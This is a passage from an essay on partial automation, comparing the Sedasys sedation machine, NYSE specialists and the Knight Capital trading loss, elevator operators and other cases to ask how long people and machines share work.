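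Sedasys also had commercial weaknesses. Many doctors and patients preferred deeper sedation than it could legally provide, and older or sicker patients still needed an anesthesia professional. News reports put the machine's cost at about $150 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anesthesiologist. But insurers paid anesthesiologists separately, so the saving often went to the insurer instead of the clinic. If a clinic did 2,000 colonoscopies a year and an anesthesiologist cost $1,000 each time, switching every patient to Sedasys would save the insurer $2 million and cost the clinic $300,000, unless the insurer agreed to share the gain. Patients also had little reason to ask for the cheaper option. From 2015, Medicare patients no longer paid a share of the anesthesia bill for screening colonoscopies.

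Weak sales and narrow use therefore seem the better explanation, with professional resistance partly responsible for the narrow use. Johnson & Johnson was also cutting costs across its medical device business in 2016, so it had little reason to keep a product with modest sales. Cost pressure removes people from the work only if whoever chooses the method also keeps the savings. An accounting firm that charges a fixed fee for a monthly close keeps everything it saves on review, so it has a much stronger incentive to cut staff than the colonoscopy clinic did.

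### Stock trading and Knight Capital

On the New York Stock Exchange, brokers used to carry orders across the floor to a specialist, who ran the market in a particular company's shares. In 1976 the exchange began sending small orders to specialists electronically, but the specialists still completed the trades for about another thirty years.

Regulation helped end it. In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that generally stopped a trading venue from ignoring a better price displayed elsewhere. The rules protected only prices that a computer could reach immediately, so a specialist who took several seconds to respond could lose the trade. The exchange automated most of its trading by early 2007. According to the SEC, the average time to complete a small order there fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. The exchange's share of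 trading in its own listed stocks still dropped from 79% to 25%, as faster competitors took business.

Many investors now delegate trading to software at a roughly intermediate level of detail. A fund manager might place an order to sell a million shares by the end of the day, which traders call a parent order. An algorithm splits it into thousands of smaller child orders and chooses their timing, size and venue. The manager chooses what to sell, but nobody approves the child orders. Other funds also let software choose what to buy and sell, within limits that people set.

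Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, because of an error in its automated trading system. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and a reused setting activated an old function on that server. The system filled each "parent" order by sending smaller "child" orders to the market, and the old function kept sending them after the parent order was complete. Knight made more than four million trades from 212 parent orders. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

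Knight's reliance on people to monitor its trading was part of the problem. The SEC found that the firm's main tool for monitoring risk depended entirely on staff to notice trouble. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automated control enforced it. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of positions, or roughly $2.5 million per second. At that average rate, it would have passed the limit within the first second. Reviewing four million trades at one second each would have taken more than 1,100 hours.

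The SEC's 2010 market access rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. People set and review the limits, and the chief executive certifies the controls every year, but the rule doesn't require a person to approve individual orders. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

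Later safeguards followed the same approach. Exchanges offered "kill switches" that cancel all of a firm's orders at once, and European rules have required trading firms to have one since 2018. Those rules also require staff to monitor algorithmic trading in real time, so people remain responsible for stopping it. In 2017, the American industry's own regulator extended licensing from traders to the people who design trading algorithms, who must now register and pass an exam.

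For AI agents, the closest equivalent would be a cap on what an agent may spend or change before software stops it. Caps work well in trading because a computer can measure a position in dollars at any moment. It would be much harder to write a cap that catches an agent's misunderstanding of how a company treats a supplier, since each entry might look normal.

### How elevator operators disappeared

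Passengers could operate some elevators by push button as early as the 1890s, yet large buildings had operators for more than half a century after that. The public's fear of riding alone, which popular accounts often blame, did play some part. When manufacturers began to sell driverless elevators for offices, they added emergency telephones, prominent stop buttons and sometimes recorded voices to reassure people. But the evidence of fear is mostly anecdotal, and passengers seem to have got used to the new elevators within a few years.

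The technology was also less ready than the dates suggest. Early push-button elevators answered one call at a time, which suited a small apartment building but would not have handled the morning rush in a 30-story office building. In 1924, the manufacturer Otis introduced a system that started, stopped and leveled the car automatically. An operator still worked the doors and pressed the buttons for the floors that passengers named, while a starter in the lobby decided when each car should leave. Otis did not sell a system that could coordinate a group of cars through rush hour without operators until around 1950.

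The elevator operator's reduced job therefore lasted about 26 years in tall buildings, from 1924 until a full replacement went on sale in 1950. She didn't choose the destination or, in a busy building, when to leave. Her job was much like that of a driver on London's Victoria line.

In September 1945, about 15,000 elevator operators, doormen and other building workers in New York went on strike. Much of the city's office work stopped for most of a week, because few people could walk up 20 floors. Many histories treat the strike as the turning point toward automatic elevators. It showed owners how much they depended on the operators and probably made them keener to automate, but they could not do so in the busiest buildings until new systems arrived a few years later. The union won concessions because it could close buildings, but that power also made replacing the operators more valuable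 to owners.

Building rules gave elevator operators' jobs only limited protection. Safety codes generally required an attendant in a hand-operated car because a careless passenger could stop it between floors or open a door at the wrong moment. Once an owner installed automatic controls and self-locking doors, the reason for the requirement usually disappeared. A few old hand-operated elevators still have operators.

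Building owners then switched to automatic elevators to save on operators' wages. In the 1950s, Otis advertised savings of up to $7,000 a year for each car. At that rate, a conversion costing $30,000, an invented but plausible figure, would pay for itself in a little over four years. New buildings needed no conversion, and by the 1970s operators were rare.

### The cases side by side

The table adds aircraft, trains and cars. "Years it lasted" counts only the period in which people and machines shared the work.

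| Case | Human role left | Years it lasted | Main force | What ended or sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, US | Read every scan, sometimes with software | 28 so far, since 1998 | Payment and approval rules | Rules, malpractice cover and rising demand sustain it |
| Sedasys | Set the dose and stand by | 3 (2013–2016) | Weak sales | The maker withdrew it and people kept the work |
| New York Stock Exchange | Complete trades that arrive electronically | About 30 (1976–2007) | Competition on speed | New rules favored automatic prices |
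| Elevators in tall buildings | Press buttons and work doors | About 26 (1924–1950), longer in older buildings | Wages | Automatic control of groups of cars |
| Aircraft | Two pilots choose each piece of the flight | About 45 so far | Safety certification | Regulators demand proof, and airlines would save little |
| Trains (Victoria line) | Work the doors and stand by | 58 so far | Cost of conversion | Old tunnels and platforms sustain it |
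| Cars (Level 3, US) | Take over when the car asks | About 2 (from late 2023) | High cost and weak demand | Mercedes dropped it in favor of a cheaper Level 2 system |

People still share the work in three of the seven cases, but the cases weren't chosen at random, so that proportion is poor evidence of how often partial automation lasts. Writers on automation choose famous successes and failures, and long-lived arrangements have more time to become famous. A job that was partly automated for only 18 months in one insurance office probably left no record.

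Studying only the cases where partial automation lasted can be misleading. To take invented numbers, suppose 100 jobs become partly automated. Twenty are in heavily regulated sectors, where half of the arrangements last 30 years. The other 80 are in ordinary businesses, where one in 20 lasts that long. After 30 years, 14 arrangements remain, ten of them in regulated sectors. A researcher who studied only those 14 would find plenty of reasons why people stay, although 86 of the 100 arrangements had ended. For an accounting firm that needs no license to use an agent, the relevant survival rate would be 5%.

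A better method is to start with a list of jobs made before anyone knew what would happen to them. The economist James Bessen did this with about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared mainly because of automation. His finding helps correct forecasts like Hinton's, but it counts job titles, not the work people do under them. A radiologist who read only the mammograms that software could not clear would still count as a radiologist.
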